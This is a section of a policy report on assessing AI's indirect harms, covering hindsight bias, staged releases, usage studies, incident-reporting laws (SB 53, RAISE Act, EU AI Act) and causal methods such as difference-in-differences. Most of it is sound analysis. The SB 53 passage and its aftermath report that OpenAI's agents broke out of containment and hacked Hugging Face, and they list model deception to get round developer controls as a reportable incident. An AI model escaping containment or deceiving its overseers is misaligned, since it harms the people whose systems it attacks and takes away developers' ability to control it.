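### Hindsight, and harms that never happened

All these cases look more predictable now than they did at the time, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them an outcome, true or false. Those who were told an outcome judged it to have been more likely than other readers did, and they tended not to notice that being told had influenced them.

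Some testers thought the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off, and their unease now looks like a clear warning because the update went badly. But testers may often feel uneasy. Suppose they have doubts about 20 of every 100 updates, and four of those 20 turn out to be harmful. A company that blocked all 20 would stop four harmful updates and 16 good ones. Blocking them might still be worthwhile, but it is a much harder decision than the one OpenAI appears, in retrospect, to have faced. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and has not said how often its testers had doubts about the others.

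The warnings about colonoscopy and exam grades have the same problem, because professional guidelines mention many risks that never materialise and MPs criticise many policies that turn out fine. Judging how seriously an assessor should have taken a warning requires knowing how often similar warnings were wrong. Nobody seems to have collected that information for AI.

It is even harder to find out how often assessments succeed. Suppose that each of three companies plans 100 launches:

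| | Launches that would cause serious indirect harm | Caught and fixed by the assessment | Harmful launches the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Company B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Company C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Company A's assessments prevent three-quarters of the harm and Company C's prevent none, but their public records are identical because C makes simpler products. Case studies and incident databases include only the harms that still occurred (the last column). They can show that a particular assessment failed, but not whether assessments in general catch 75% of indirect harms or none.

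There is occasionally some evidence about the missing numbers. Ofqual tested 11 or 12 versions of its grading model on earlier results before it chose one. Some of the rejected versions might have been considerably worse, but students could not protest about them because they never received the grades those versions would have given.

A company could record every launch it delayed or changed because of an assessment, along with the harm it expected to avoid. This record would show whether the assessments ever affect decisions. It would be weaker evidence of how much harm they prevent, because the company would have to estimate what would have happened otherwise and would have an obvious reason to overstate the harm.

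## Monitoring after deployment and assessing whole sectors

Forecasts of indirect effects are hard to make and rarely checked, but some effects can be measured after deployment instead. Within months, Freelancer.com's records let Cui and colleagues measure employers' loss of trust in tailored cover letters. Such measurement requires somebody to collect suitable data on enough people and then show that the AI system caused the change.

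### Releasing a system in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few people, looks for problems and then widens access. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing a small version in February and the full one, about twelve times larger, in November. In between, it worked with outside researchers, including a team at Cornell University that found readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

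The evidence from those nine months was reassuring about GPT-2 but of little use for judging language models in general. Students began handing in AI-written essays in large numbers only after much better models became available in a form anyone could use.

A small trial can also miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of including nobody it harms. The developer would need around 30,000 users for a 95% chance of at least one case, and would still have to recognise it. A trial of a hiring screener with a few employers is also too small to show third-order effects. The vendor could come closer to testing the whole market by offering the screener to every employer in one city before selling it elsewhere.

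Monitoring a model after deployment only helps if the developer can still withdraw it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded. Every version of GPT-2, for example, was available to download.

### Usage studies

Developers can also study what people do with a product once it is popular. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), co-written by OpenAI employees, used software to sort a sample of more than a million conversations by topic, so that no researcher needed to read them. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Most of this change came from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT, rather than from new users with other interests. An assessment of how people used ChatGPT in mid-2024 would therefore have been out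 of date within a year.

Anthropic's Economic Index found that the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a whole task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% around the start of 2025 to 39% that August. This could be an early sign of overreliance, but people may also have delegated more because the models had become more reliable.

Usage records cover only what happens inside the product. They could show that a teenager talks to a chatbot for three hours a night, but not whether she has stopped seeing her friends. The company also chooses what to study and publish, and the commercial pressures that Reuel and colleagues' interviewees described probably apply here too.

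### What developers must report

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, leaves developers less choice. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's preamble describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, but its definition of an incident covers few of them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an incident must be one of the following:

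- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a "single incident" could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

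The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates across many incidents. Suppose fraudsters use a model to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each fraud is a separate incident. The fraudsters are also directing the model, so it is not acting without human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act, which IRMI says takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definitions but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers still do not have to report effects that fall outside the definitions, and under the bill text from the New York State Senate, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

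The EU's definition is broader. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, including those a system causes "indirectly". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that a system's failure causes a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without that failure. One example is an AI system that misreads a scan, leading a doctor to give the wrong treatment.

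All the draft's examples of indirect harm start with a mistake by the system. The European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, but applicants can adapt to a screener that performs exactly as planned. The draft also interprets infringements of fundamental rights narrowly, as significant interference on a large scale. It gives the sensible reason that authorities could otherwise receive a flood of reports that need no action.

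| Effect | California and New York | EU draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A screener excludes candidates because of their gender | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Employers stop trusting written applications | Not reportable | Not reportable, because no system failed |
| Several vendors' screeners reject the same people | Not reportable | Not reportable as a combined effect |
| Doctors lose skills after using an AI medical device | Not reportable | Not reportable, because makers of such devices report only rights infringements under this article |
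| A user develops a serious psychological illness | Not reportable, unless it results from a catastrophic risk or loss of control | Reportable if a failure of a high-risk system caused it |

Even a sudden, widely reported event can fall outside the American definition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, which leaves out many near misses.

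OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November the state sued the company. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had and what they changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Governments could act without a mandatory report because the hack was public, but a slow harm may never produce an event for them to react to.

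SB 53 draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned. That report listed job displacement among AI's systemic effects, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The legislature then deliberately limited the reporting duty to catastrophic risks. This choice is defensible. A developer cannot report job displacement "within 15 days of discovering" it, because it has no date of discovery and no developer has the employment records. Governments need to measure slow harms of this kind regularly.

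The reports that developers do make will be of limited use to outsiders, because both states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. California must produce these summaries annually from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy. It says California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

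### Access to platforms' data

Researchers may look for effects that neither a company nor a regulator has thought of, but they need data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to the internal data of the largest platforms. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou et al., 2025) describes the procedure. A researcher applies to a national regulator and explains which systemic risk she wants to study. The regulator in the platform's home country decides how she should get the data and sends the platform a formal request. The platform can propose changes, and mediation may follow.

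Researchers must specify the data they want, which is difficult when they don't know what the platform holds. For example, they might ask how many times TikTok recommended a video, when the company also has a more useful record of why it did so. Goanta and colleagues also expect most requests to go to Ireland and the Netherlands, where many platforms have their EU headquarters, and fear that this could overwhelm the regulators there.

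Goanta and colleagues use Romania's 2024 presidential election to show what data researchers would need. A little-known candidate won the first round after a surge of support on TikTok, and the constitutional court annulled the result. Journalists and intelligence agencies found signs of fake engagement, undisclosed payments to influencers and the use of livestream gifts to promote political content. But the journalists had to collect TikTok's data from outside the company, and the agencies did not explain their methods. With internal data, a researcher could compare how often TikTok recommended the candidate's videos with and without the suspicious accounts' activity. Goanta and colleagues propose such studies but did not have the data to carry them out.

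Nobody has a similar right to data from the makers of hiring software. Bommasani and colleagues had to rely on pymetrics's goodwill.

### Showing that AI caused a change

Suppose firms in one city start using an AI tool for customer service, and a year later the city has 10% fewer customer service jobs. The cause may be the tool, but it may also be a recession, higher interest rates or a large employer's move abroad. Changes in trust are just as hard to explain, since people may lose faith in job applications or the news for reasons unrelated to AI.

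One solution is to compare the city with a similar one where firms did not adopt the tool. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because they subtract the change in one city from the change in the other.

| | Jobs before | Jobs a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A, with the tool | 10,000 | 9,000 | −10% |
| City B, without it | 8,000 | 7,600 | −5% |
| **Difference** | | | **−5 percentage points** |

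If City A had followed City B's trend, it would have lost 500 jobs even without the tool. The tool's estimated effect is therefore the other 500 job losses, half of what a before-and-after comparison would give.

The estimate depends on the assumption that both cities would have changed at the same rate without the tool. Researchers can check this against earlier years. If City A's jobs had already been shrinking three percentage points a year faster than City B's, the tool would account for only two points, or 200 jobs.

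Spillovers are a more serious problem for indirect effects. Suppose that firms moved 200 of City B's remaining jobs there from City A because of the tool. Without those jobs, City B would have had 7,400, a fall of 7.5%. At that rate, City A would have lost 750 jobs without the tool, so the tool accounts for only 250 of its losses, and 200 of those jobs moved to City B. The tool therefore eliminated 50 jobs across the two cities, a tenth of the original estimate.

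A staggered rollout gives stronger evidence. If City B gets the tool a year after City A, and City C a year after that, researchers can see whether jobs fall in each city soon after the tool arrives, a pattern that a recession would be unlikely to produce. They should compare City B with places still waiting for the tool, because its effects on City A may still be growing. Vendors often launch products gradually, so they could randomize the order at little extra cost.

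ChatGPT came out in most countries on the same day, so researchers have to compare something other than countries. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the first version of the paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen since late 2022 by 13% relative to the least exposed, after accounting for shocks that affected a whole firm. Interest rates rose and technology companies cut back on hiring over the same period, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology firms.

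By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark by the end of 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The study surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. It compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not.

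Both findings could be right, because employers can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of their existing staff. The two countries also have different labour markets, and AI models have improved a great deal since these data were collected. Still, two careful studies with excellent records look this different more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, so time alone does not make an indirect effect easy to observe.

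Experiments avoid much of this difficulty, and researchers can sometimes run them before a system is in wide use. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two AI maths tutors on nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. The experiment identified a second-order effect, reliance on the chatbot, and a way to reduce it. A school district could run a similar trial in a few classrooms before buying a product for everyone.

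### Assessing a whole sector

A regulator can ask questions that no single company could answer, as in strategic environmental assessment. Finance is the best-developed example. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of the responding firms already used AI. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those that firms named, a share no individual bank could have calculated.

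In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee published an assessment of risks to the whole system, warning that firms relying on similar models could misjudge the same risks or make the same trades, which would amplify a shock. This is the small-share problem, which the committee was in a position to see. The assessment led mainly to plans for more monitoring and included no estimate of how likely or how large such an event might be. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. In a stress test, a regulator gives every firm the same hypothetical crisis and examines their combined reactions, so it could provide the missing estimate before a real crisis occurs.

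*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report funded by Germany's federal research ministry, covers environmental effects across several sectors, beyond the electricity and water that AI uses. It is based on a literature review and interviews with six experts, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. The report groups the risks into three levels. The first is structural conditions that allow harms to develop, such as weak regulation and a few companies' market power. The second is mechanisms that make the harms larger, such as rebound effects. The third is the resulting damage, including depleted resources and the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge.

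The framework traces a harm back to its causes, which most company templates do not require. For instance, an oil company's assessment of an AI drilling tool might record that it saves energy per barrel. A sector assessor would also ask whether cheaper drilling leads companies to extract more oil. But Schön and colleagues did not measure any of these effects, and they say that their interviews illustrate the problems but do not show how common they are.

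They recommend making standardised assessments of systemic risk a condition for releasing models. That seems premature, because their own report found the risks hard to quantify. It would also make individual developers responsible for assessing systemic risk, though they usually have the least information about a whole sector. Two of their other proposals, independent verification and public reporting in standard units, would provide more of the data that a sector assessment needs.

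### If harm comes first

The obvious objection to monitoring is that it detects harm only after people have been harmed. Fast adoption makes this worse. If a screener has 50 clients at launch and the number doubles every six months, it will have 400 clients by the time researchers have the 18 months of data they need to detect a harmful effect.

A trigger agreed in advance can shorten the delay. The vendor could promise to stop signing new clients in an occupation if more than 10% of people who apply to at least four of its clients there get no recommendation, and to resume only after an outside researcher has found out why. This promise specifies a measure, a limit and a consequence, unlike OpenAI's 2023 warning about overreliance. It also doesn't require 18 months of research, because the vendor would act on a warning sign rather than proof of harm. There would be some false alarms, since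 a group of weaker applicants could push the figure above 10%.

Triggers are much less useful when an effect is irreversible, as employers' loss of trust in cover letters may be. Doctors who trained with AI from the start may never have had the skills that an out-of-practice doctor may recover. Effects like these are the best reason to predict what one can and keep the first release small. Colonoscopy trainees, for example, could do a set number of procedures without AI each month, which would preserve their skills and provide a continuing measure of them.

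Rules can also require reassessment. A fixed schedule like Canada's is harder to avoid than the EU's duty to update, which depends on the deployer's own judgement. A rule could require a vendor to carry out a review every year and whenever it reaches a trigger.

The last objection is that monitoring may be no one's responsibility. A vendor can monitor its own clients, but no vendor is responsible for the labour market, and university projects end when their grants run out. New York's law requires large developers to pay the costs of the office that oversees them, in proportionate shares, and the same arrangement could fund studies of slow effects. Some of the monitoring could be added to existing surveys. The US Census Bureau already asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. If it also asked employers which hiring software they use and how much weight they give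 to written applications, researchers could track a third-order effect that no vendor's assessment would cover.
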